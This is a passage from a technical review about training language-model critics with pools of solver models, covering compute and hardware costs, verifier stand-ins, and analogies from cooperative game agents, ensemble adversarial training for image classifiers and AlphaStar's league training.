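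Parameter counts can also give a misleading estimate of compute. A solver that reasons at length might write 10,000 tokens where another writes 2,000, and this fivefold difference would outweigh a doubling in size. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion, so its revisions would take less compute than the 8B solver's, although it needs nearly four times as much memory. The number of operations doesn't reliably predict running time either, because models write one token at a time but can read many at once.

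### What published runs used

In CTRL, Xie and colleagues went through their 18,820 problems twice, which comes to about 1.2 million critiques and as many revisions. There were only about 75,000 first attempts if both passes used the same ones. If every revision had reached 1,024 tokens, the limit in their tests, generating the revisions would have taken about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Taking the four attempts at each problem from four different solvers wouldn't change any of these counts. For a fixed number of samples, a pool changes only the average compute per sample. CTRL's single solver had 32 billion parameters. Replacing it with equal use of the 8B, 32B and 70B solvers would make revisions take about 15% more compute, while the 80/15/5 mix would make them take 54% less.

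Xi and colleagues trained Critique-RL on eight NVIDIA A800 GPUs, with 500 steps in each of its two stages. They don't report how long this took, and Xie and colleagues report neither their hardware nor their training time. We therefore can't compare the two methods in GPU-hours, or say how many a pool would have added to either.

### More solvers or more data

A pool should be compared with a single-solver run that uses the same amount of compute. The compute for 1,000 attempts by the 8B solver is enough for only about 345 attempts from a pool that uses all three solvers equally, based on the totals in the table. The pool is worthwhile only if the variety makes up for the smaller number of attempts.

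The earlier formula for the uncertainty in a critic's average gain, B/N + W/M, gives a rough idea of when a pool is better than a single solver. In the earlier example, where solvers typically differed from the overall average by 4 points, one solver gave a standard deviation of 4.2 points. The smaller sample from three solvers gives 3.2, so the pool is better despite its higher compute requirements. The two options are equally good when solvers differ by about 2 points. If they differ by only 1 point, the single solver is better, at 1.6 points compared with 2.2.

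The case for a pool is weaker when its solvers are similar. If the three solvers' effects correlate at 0.5, the pool's standard deviation rises to 3.9 points, hardly better than the single solver's 4.2. The formula covers only the precision of a measurement, not how well a critic learns. A researcher could also use the compute for more problems, since Singh and colleagues' judges lost about as much accuracy on unfamiliar problems as they gained from retraining on stronger solvers.

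### Keeping several solvers running

At two bytes per parameter, the three solvers take up 220 GB of memory, compared with 16 GB for the 8B solver alone, plus working memory for the text they read and write. Training the critic also requires memory for gradients and other running values for every parameter, which frozen solvers don't need. At a typical 16 bytes per parameter, even an 8B critic needs 128 GB. In *MARLaaS* (2026), a system for training several models on shared hardware, a 14B model needed 4 GPUs for training and a 32B model needed 16.

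*Stronger-MAS* (2025) reports that mainstream reinforcement learning frameworks mainly support one model with one set of GPUs, and its own system gives each model a separate set. The system in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) spreads the work of different models evenly across devices by default. An even split would be inefficient for a pool of models of different sizes. If each of the three solvers had a third of the GPUs and wrote the same number of revisions, the 8B solver's GPUs would be busy only about 11% of the time and would sit idle until the 70B solver finished.

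*FlexMARL* (Jiang, Sang et al., 2026) measured this kind of waste in teams of models that help online merchants. When each model had fixed hardware for training, the chips were active only 18.8% of the time on average. FlexMARL instead moves idle models to ordinary memory and gives the hardware to whichever model needs it. Swapping the largest model timed took 11 seconds. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng et al., 2026) likewise puts all models on one set of GPUs and frees the memory of inactive ones. For a solver pool, the software could load one solver, generate all of its revisions for the batch, and then load the next. Swapping should also be faster than in FlexMARL, because a frozen solver has only its weights to move.

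Swapping saves memory, but a large solver can still hold up the others. Jiang and colleagues tested three teams of different sizes.

| Team | Total parameters | Time to generate a sample (s) | Total time per sample (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five 32B models | 160 billion | 96.2 | 160.3 |
| Three 32B and seven 14B models | 194 billion | 96.7 | 132.5 |
| Fifteen 14B models | 210 billion | 35.4 | 41.9 |

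The mixed team took as long to generate a sample as the all-32B team, while the 14B team was much faster despite having the most parameters in total. The largest models seem to have determined the generation time. The models in a team pass work to one another, so one slow model delays the rest. Solvers in a pool work independently, but each critic update still has to wait for the slowest solver if it uses the whole batch.

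Much of that waiting is avoidable. FlexMARL calculates gradients as results arrive but updates the weights only when the batch is complete. This cut the time per sample from 256 to 126 seconds on one dataset. Final accuracy was 90.1%, compared with 90.3% for ordinary synchronous training. Updating a critic on whichever revisions arrived first would be riskier, because its early updates would come mostly from small, fast solvers.

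Another way to avoid holding the solver in memory is to pay for a hosted model. Training needs only the solver's text, which is why Xie and colleagues treat their solver as a black box. Writing 1.2 million revisions of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $360 at the price Feng and colleagues used for a 7B model ($0.30 per million tokens), plus the charge for input tokens. Larger models cost more, and a provider may change or withdraw a model partway through training.

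### When checking is the main cost

Comparing an answer with a key takes almost no compute, and running tests on a short program takes little. A judge model can take much more. If a 70B judge reads 2,500 tokens for each of the eight revisions, it performs 2,800 trillion operations, more than the 70B solver needs to write the revisions. The judge uses the same compute whichever solver wrote the revision, so with this judge an equal pool would take only 1.3 times as much compute as the 8B solver alone.

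Checks use the most compute when they require an experiment. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Less, Evolve More*, trained critics to predict whether an agent's proposed change to a machine-learning program would help. Checking such a change means training and testing a model. The critics write out their reasoning, but the study used only their verdicts, so it didn't test written advice that a solver acts on.

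Bai and colleagues then used these critics to reward solvers for good proposals. The critic judged each proposal 16 times. If at most three verdicts differed from the majority, the majority verdict became the reward. Otherwise, the system ran the real experiment.

Each training step had 256 proposals, and each run was limited to 10,000 real checks. Checking every proposal reached that limit in about 40 steps. With the critic, only 36.3% of proposals needed a real check, so training could continue for about 110 steps, or 2.75 times as long. The 9B solver's average score across 11 areas of machine learning rose from 18.75 to 19.57 when the system checked every proposal, and from 18.75 to 25.21 with the critic. A 35B solver improved by a similar amount.

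The 2.75-fold advantage counts only real checks. Bai and colleagues note that total compute doesn't fall by the same factor, because the critic's verdicts also use compute. The critics' training and test data also contained about 28,000 results from real experiments, and Bai and colleagues had discarded about 9,000 more to balance the outcomes. Each of the two runs with a critic avoided about 18,000 checks, so together they only roughly offset the experiments used to build the critics. Replacing real checks with a critic is worthwhile if several solvers or long training runs share it, which could make it a good fit for a pool.

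The stand-in also introduces errors. On Bai and colleagues' benchmark, the rule sent about 30% of proposals for a real check and caught about 70% of the critic's mistakes; the rest would become wrong rewards. The share of proposals needing a check rose to 36.3% in the training runs. One possible reason is that the critics had learned from proposals written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the new ones came from Qwen models. In a varied pool, a stand-in may therefore save less compute, or be confidently wrong more often, with solvers unlike those it learned from. Regular real checks on a random sample of each solver's proposals would help catch this.

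### Ways to cut the bill

The next table applies four other savings, one at a time, to the pool that uses all three solvers equally.

| Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Use the 8B, 32B and 70B solvers for 80%, 15% and 5% of attempts | 50% |
| Skip revisions for two-thirds of training | 50% |
| Write four critiques per attempt instead of eight | 45% |
| Use each first attempt twice | 5% |

Relying mostly on small solvers is the simplest of these, but the critic may then be poorly prepared for strong ones, as Singh and colleagues' judges were after training on weak solvers. If the 70B solver has a 5% share and only a third of its groups are mixed, it supplies only about 2% of the groups the critic can learn from. Giving it harder problems, where its revisions sometimes fail, would help.

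Small models can replace large ones with little loss in performance in some settings. Feng and colleagues had a 7B model decide when a team needed to search, and 3B models do the searching and answering. The team performed almost as well as one of three 7B models, with 31.6% less delay and 41.8% lower running costs. But a solver pool is meant to show the critic a range of mistakes and responses to advice, and a small solver can't reproduce those of a large one.

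Training can skip revisions by rewarding the critic only for its verdict on the first attempt, as Tang and colleagues did for two-thirds of their training steps. Dropping revisions altogether gave lower accuracy in Xi and colleagues' tests with a 3B model on MATH. Accuracy after revision was 44.2% with a critic that had only supervised fine-tuning, 45.9% after the verdict stage and 48.6% after both stages, so more than half of the improvement came from the stage that needs revisions. Skipping the verdict stage instead gave 47.6%. The verdict stage takes less compute and improves accuracy when added to the revision stage, but it is a poor replacement for it.

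With fewer critiques per attempt, the revisions in a group are more likely to all succeed or all fail. Going from eight critiques to four matters little for a solver that succeeds half the time, since 88% of its groups remain mixed. For one that succeeds 95% of the time, the share of mixed groups falls from 34% to 19%. In the earlier example of a weak, a middling and a strong solver with equal chosen weights, the same change would raise the middling solver's effective weight from 67% to 77%, so saving compute this way loses some of the pool's variety.

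Smaller groups also have noisier averages. Averaging rewards over several solvers could reduce the noise, but it may also lower accuracy. Feng and colleagues trained three separate 7B models as a search team. The team's accuracy was 28.0% when all three models shared one average and one standard deviation for their rewards, and 43.8% when each model had its own. Their models had different jobs and were all learning, so the effect may be smaller for one critic with frozen solvers.

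Reusing first attempts saves little compute because each attempt leads to eight revisions. The main risk of reuse is that the critic memorises the attempts. Xie and colleagues used four attempts per problem to limit this overfitting. Stored attempts also go out of date if the solver is still learning.

A smaller critic would save compute with every solver. In the worked example, the 8B critic's writing and updates take 256 trillion operations per attempt, and a 32B critic's would take four times as many. But a small critic may give little useful advice. Xie and colleagues first tested untrained critics that could see the results of running the code. With a 7B critic, 7B and 14B solvers got fewer problems right, and a 32B solver did no better or worse. A 32B critic raised the 32B solver's total by half. This is weak evidence, because their percentages suggest that each solver got only about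 ten problems right without a critic, but it was one reason they chose a 32B critic.

Researchers can combine these savings. The 80/15/5 mix with four critiques per attempt uses about 422 trillion operations per attempt, less than the 544 trillion for the 8B solver alone with eight. A pool therefore need not use more compute than an ordinary single-solver run. However, the 8B solver alone with four critiques would use only 288 trillion, allowing almost 50% more attempts than the pool for the same compute.

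## Varied partners, opponents and environments elsewhere in machine learning

Researchers have trained few critics on pools of solvers, but they have trained many game-playing agents with varied partners, opponents and levels. These agents are usually small, so one team can train dozens of partners and change one kind of variety at a time. None of the experiments involved written critiques, so they are only suggestive evidence of what to expect from a solver pool.

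### Two meanings of population training

"Population-based training" originally named a method for tuning a learner's settings, which a solver pool does not do. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained many copies of a model side by side, each with its own settings. One such setting was the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. In one version, a copy in the bottom 20% by performance took over the weights and settings of a random copy from the top 20%. It then moved each setting up or down by a fifth and continued training.

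On a set of 3D tasks, the best agent in a population of 40 trained with the method averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for the best of 40 copies that kept their original random settings. Populations of ten or fewer gave more erratic results, and adding copies helped less beyond 20 to 40.

The copies never interact, and each one trains on the same tasks it would have trained on alone. Copying also makes the population more alike, because weak members become versions of strong ones. A researcher could use this method to choose a critic's learning rate while training every copy with the same solver, but this would add no variety to the critic's training. Some later papers on cooperative games use the same name for training one agent with many different partners, which is the idea behind a solver pool.

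### Fictitious Co-Play

The closest parallel to a solver pool is Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two chefs share a kitchen. The chefs put three tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it in a dish, and both get the same reward for each delivery.

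An agent can learn a cooperative game through self-play, which means practising with copies of itself, but it picks up habits that only its copies share. In a cooking game with a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, two chefs can avoid blocking each other by both walking clockwise or both walking anticlockwise. An agent that has only walked clockwise will block a partner coming the other way.

FCP tries to prevent this in two stages.

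1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random start, and save checkpoints along the way.
2. Freeze three checkpoints of each agent, and train a new agent with partners drawn at random from these 96.

The three checkpoints are the untrained agent, the finished agent and the one that came closest to half the finished agent's score. Different starts produce different habits, and different checkpoints produce different levels of skill. The objective has the same form as the one for a solver pool with equal weights:

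J(π) = (1/96) Σⱼ E[reward of π with partner j].

Strouse and colleagues tested the new agent with partners it had not trained with, including a model that imitated human players. They also varied the pool by leaving out the earlier checkpoints or by giving the partners different network designs. The table shows the average number of deliveries per game across five kitchens.

| Test partner | FCP | Without earlier checkpoints | With varied designs | Varied designs, without earlier checkpoints |
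|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Leaving out the earlier checkpoints more than halved deliveries with the human-like partner. It also shrank the pool from 96 partners to 32, but pool size can't explain the drop, because in a separate test a pool of 12 partners of varied skill (four agents with three checkpoints each) led to 8.4 deliveries, many more than the 32 experts did. Varying the network design helped only when the earlier checkpoints were missing.

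One reason may be specific to the game. Strouse and colleagues noticed that people rarely move, and fully trained self-play agents are not used to partners like that, while FCP's pool included some. The result for untrained agents is also weak evidence about new kinds of partner, since a third of the training pool were untrained agents.

More partners helped up to a point. Each partner needed about 1 billion game steps of training, the same as the final agent, so the training required for a larger pool is easy to estimate.

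| Agents trained for the pool | Partners, with checkpoints | Deliveries with human-like partner | Total game steps (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 8.4 | 5 |
| 8 | 24 | 9.1 | 9 |
| 16 | 48 | 10.2 | 17 |
| 32 | 96 | 10.6 | 33 |
| 64 | 192 | 10.4 | 65 |
| 128 | 384 | 10.8 | 129 |

Going from 4 agents to 32 took 6.6 times as many steps and raised deliveries by 26%. Differences beyond 32 agents are within the variation between training runs.

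In the final test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents. Teams with an FCP agent made significantly more deliveries than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a group that had learned together, or an agent trained with a model of human play. People also preferred FCP agents as partners, although their preference for FCP over the agent trained with the human model was only just significant (p = 0.047). The version without earlier checkpoints did much worse with people too. Tests with artificial partners, which are easier to run than human trials, had therefore predicted which pool would work better with people. This is encouraging for anyone who tests critics on small held-out solvers first.

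### When more variety doesn't help

An agent can score well on average and still fail completely with some partners. *PopGen* (2026) generates populations of partners with different behaviours. In its experiments, agents trained by self-play or FCP scored zero with their worst held-out partners in two games, including Overcooked. Larger PopGen populations were more diverse and raised the worst-case score.

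Training on the most varied population does not always produce the best agent. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) built a population for Overcooked with more varied behaviour than any they compared it with, but the agent trained on it coordinated worse with new partners. Several measures of diversity did not predict coordination, which seemed to depend instead on whether the population taught the agent to infer what its partner was doing.

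These findings needn't conflict, because partners can differ in ways that don't require a different response. Solvers could likewise write very differently but need the same advice.

Explicitly modelling the partner can also help. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) used populations of 12 agents with three checkpoints each. In most kitchen layouts, an agent that inferred its partner's strategy beat an ordinary agent trained on the same population. It lost in the layout where a counter separates the chefs and neither can make soup alone.

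A pool may not be necessary. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) describes E3T, a more efficient method that trains no population in advance. E3T makes a partner by mixing the agent's own behaviour with random moves, and the agent also learns to predict what the partner will do. The obvious equivalent for a critic, a single solver sampled at a high temperature, adds few new kinds of mistake.

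### Varying the kitchen instead of the partner

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, kept self-play but varied the task. A single agent practised with itself across kitchens from a program that could generate up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ different ones. They call this method cross-environment cooperation (CEC).

A simpler game shows why varying the environment might help with new partners. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and must step onto different green squares. In a fixed layout, self-play agents can settle on a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner that learned the opposite rule. When the squares and starting positions change every game, no such rule works for long. In this game, CEC agents scored 0.931 with new partners in a layout they had never seen, close to a perfect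 player's 0.955.

In Overcooked, Jha and colleagues trained every method for 3 billion steps. FCP and E3T agents trained on the kitchens used for testing, but CEC agents did not. Pairs of separately trained CEC agents still outscored pairs of FCP or E3T agents. On 100 further kitchens that no method had trained on, FCP and E3T scored zero.

The results with people were more mixed. In a study with 80 participants and two kitchens, CEC scored significantly higher than FCP but lower than E3T. But participants rated CEC as more adaptable and less frustrating than E3T, and it bumped into them less often. E3T may have scored higher partly because it had trained in those kitchens.

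Jha and colleagues also trained CEC agents for another 100 million steps, about 3% of the original training, on a single kitchen. This improved cooperation with new partners in that kitchen but lowered scores in unfamiliar ones. The experiment roughly parallels training a critic on a broad pool and then adapting it to one solver, and it suggests that even brief adaptation could make the critic less effective with other solvers.

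Training on varied tasks does not fully replace training with varied partners. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. Separately trained CEC agents still formed their own habits. They coped well with new goal positions but worse with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as an agent trained with varied partners and positions together.

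The combined method also did best when playing Overcooked with 73 people, beating CEC, FCP and three other methods that use populations. E3T was not in the comparison, although it had beaten CEC with people in the earlier study. Varied partners may not account for the whole lead, because Zhang and colleagues also trained their agent to predict the next state of the game, and removing that training lowered its scores. They report that Jha and colleagues had tried to combine the two kinds of variety with a standard model and got poor results, so a learner may need extra help to benefit from both at once.

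A new problem is to a critic roughly what a new kitchen is to an agent in CEC. Critics trained with a single solver already see many problems, so, as in CEC, their tasks vary but their partner does not. Zhang and colleagues' result therefore gives some reason to expect that adding a second solver would help.

### How many training levels an agent needs

The cleanest measurements of variety's effect come from single-player games, because researchers can change the number of levels while keeping total training fixed. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels. They trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels, always for 200 million steps. In almost every game, agents overfit badly to small sets of levels. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do about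 as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

In CoinRun, the forerunner of the set, the player has to reach a coin at the far end of a level while avoiding obstacles. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained two kinds of network for 256 million steps each. The table shows the percentage of levels they solved.

| Training levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels | Smaller network, new levels |
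|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 66.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 70.5 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 72.5 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 75.6 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 78.4 |
| 8,000 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 84.0 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 87.6 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 90.0 |

The larger network's score on its training levels hardly changed, while its score on new levels rose by 32 points. Testing only on the training levels would have missed this improvement, and critics need to be tested on held-out solvers for the same reason.

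The learner's capacity mattered about as much as variety. The larger network trained on 2,000 levels did slightly better than the smaller one trained on unlimited levels. A small critic might likewise fail to use a varied pool, as the smaller of Gandhi and colleagues' two critics may have done.

The amount of variety needed also depends on the task. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues found that agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of them but only 87.5% of new ones. The gap closed only with about 128,000 training mazes.

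These numbers of levels don't carry over to numbers of solvers, because even a single solver produces a different attempt at every problem. The curves are a better guide to how many problems a critic should practise on, and no comparable curve exists for the number of solvers.

### Attacks from several fixed models

Image classifiers offer a test of variety with only a handful of models. An attacker can often fool a classifier by changing each pixel slightly in the direction that most increases its error:

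x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(h(x), y)).

Here x is the image, y its correct label, h the classifier, L its loss and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel. Adversarial training adds such images to the training data, so that the classifier learns to label them correctly.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found a flaw in the usual form of adversarial training, which generates attacks from the classifier being trained. The classifier can reduce its loss by making its own gradient misleading, which weakens the attacks without making the classifier more robust. One such classifier mislabelled 26.6% of images under an ordinary one-step attack. The error rose to 64.8% when the attacker perturbed each image slightly at random before computing the gradient.

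The remedy was to take some of the training attacks from other models that were already trained and frozen. The classifier can't influence these attacks, so it has to learn to resist them. The table gives error rates for one classifier, Inception v3. The last column gives its error rate under the most successful of 20 attacks built on models not used in training.

| Source of training attacks | Error on unaltered images (%) | Error on one-step attack built on the classifier itself (%) | Worst error on attacks from unseen models (%) |
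|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Itself | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Itself and two fixed models | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Itself and three fixed models | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |

Adding two fixed models cut the worst error by 6.8 points. Adding a third cut it by only 0.6 more, too little to distinguish from noise, and made the classifier much more vulnerable to attacks built on the classifier itself. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from building the attacks on models other than the classifier, and that variety added little. They didn't train a version with just one fixed model on these photographs, which would have tested this more directly.

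If the same holds for critics, the case for a pool is weaker. Most critics already train with a frozen solver, which can't change its behaviour to make the critic's job easier, so they already have the separation that helped the classifiers. More solvers would add only variety. The argument for fixed outside solvers is stronger when the critic and solver learn together, because the two could adapt to each other in ways that don't help other models.

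Tramèr and colleagues also derived a limit on how far such training can generalise. In simplified form,

error on new attacks ≤ error on training attacks + difference between the two kinds of attack + terms that shrink with more data.

More data reduces only the last terms, so training against familiar attacks guarantees little against a very different attacker. Similarly, extra samples from one solver provide little information about another.

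Stronger attacks did expose this weakness. A classifier trained this way had come first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, with 95.3% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues then published it, so other teams could build attacks on it directly. In the final round, the defence with the best worst-case result added random changes to each image before passing it to this classifier, and even that defence's accuracy fell to 53.6% against the most damaging attack. The training also gave no real protection against the random-step attack when the attacker had the classifier's weights. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same criticism.

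### Leagues of opponents

In competitive games, a varied population also stops an agent from cycling through the same strategies. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reached the top human league of the strategy game StarCraft II after 12 agents had trained in a league that grew to almost 900 players, most of them saved earlier versions of the agents. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that an agent that plays only itself may learn strategy A to beat B, then C to beat A, and then B again to beat C. Practice against a mixture of past opponents breaks the cycle because the agent has to keep beating old strategies. Cycling matters less for a critic and solver, since they share a reward and neither improves by exploiting the other's latest weakness. They are more likely to find habits that work and have no reason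 to try others, a problem Jha and colleagues describe for pairs in cooperative games.

### How solver pools compare

The next table compares the three populations of models with a typical solver pool for a critic that writes feedback.

| | FCP | Ensemble adversarial training | AlphaStar | Solver pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Shared | Opposed | Opposed | Shared |
| Does the population learn too? | No | No, the outside models stay fixed | Yes | Usually not |
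| Members | 32 agents, 96 with checkpoints | 2 or 3 outside models | 12 agents, almost 900 saved players | 2 to 4 solvers so far |
| Cost of each member | 1 billion game steps to train | Attacks computed on an existing model | 32 specialised chips for 44 days | No training, but a new revision for every critique |
| Held-out tests | New agents and 114 people | Attacks from 3 unseen models | Agents that follow set human strategies, and online players | 1 to 5 unseen models |

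FCP is the closest match because its partners are frozen and share the agent's goal. But almost all of FCP's compute goes into creating partners, whereas a solver pool uses existing models and spends its compute on running them. The levelling-off at about 32 agents is therefore a poor guide to when a solver pool needs too much compute.

The analogy fails mainly because language models are pretrained on much of the same data, whereas each of FCP's agents started from random weights and learned its own way to play. Even language models from different developers share many mistakes, so adding another one to a pool may add less variety than adding another agent did in Overcooked.

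Pretraining also leaves less room for a diverse pool to help. Self-play agents often fail outright with an unfamiliar partner, because they have only their own training to go on when choosing, for example, which way to walk. Advice in English already means much the same thing to every solver, so even a critic trained with one small solver can help a far stronger model from another developer, as Polezhaev and colleagues' critic did. Training with a pool would have to improve on that result, which is harder than improving on an agent that blocks its partner's way in a corridor.

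A critic would also learn different things from weak partners than the FCP agent did. An untrained chef contributes almost nothing, so the FCP agent probably learned to do most of the cooking itself. That is useful in a kitchen, but a critic that did the equivalent would write out the whole solution. And a critic learns nothing from a solver too weak to use any advice. FCP's success with untrained partners is therefore no reason to put the weakest available models in a solver pool. Its broader finding, that a range of skill matters more than a range of network designs, is more likely to carry over to critics, and it fits the results for judges trained on weak and strong solvers.

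The FCP agents could also adapt to their human partners during a game, because they had memory and each game lasted 300 steps. A critic usually sees one attempt and writes one critique, so it has to infer what kind of solver it is advising from that attempt alone. Critics that comment repeatedly during a long task are closer to the FCP agents, because they can see whether the solver followed their last piece of advice.

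Researchers in games can test an agent with dozens of new partners and thousands of new levels. A critic's gain on five unseen solvers gives only a rough idea of how it will do on a sixth, and a sample of five could easily leave out a rare solver that the critic's advice makes worse.
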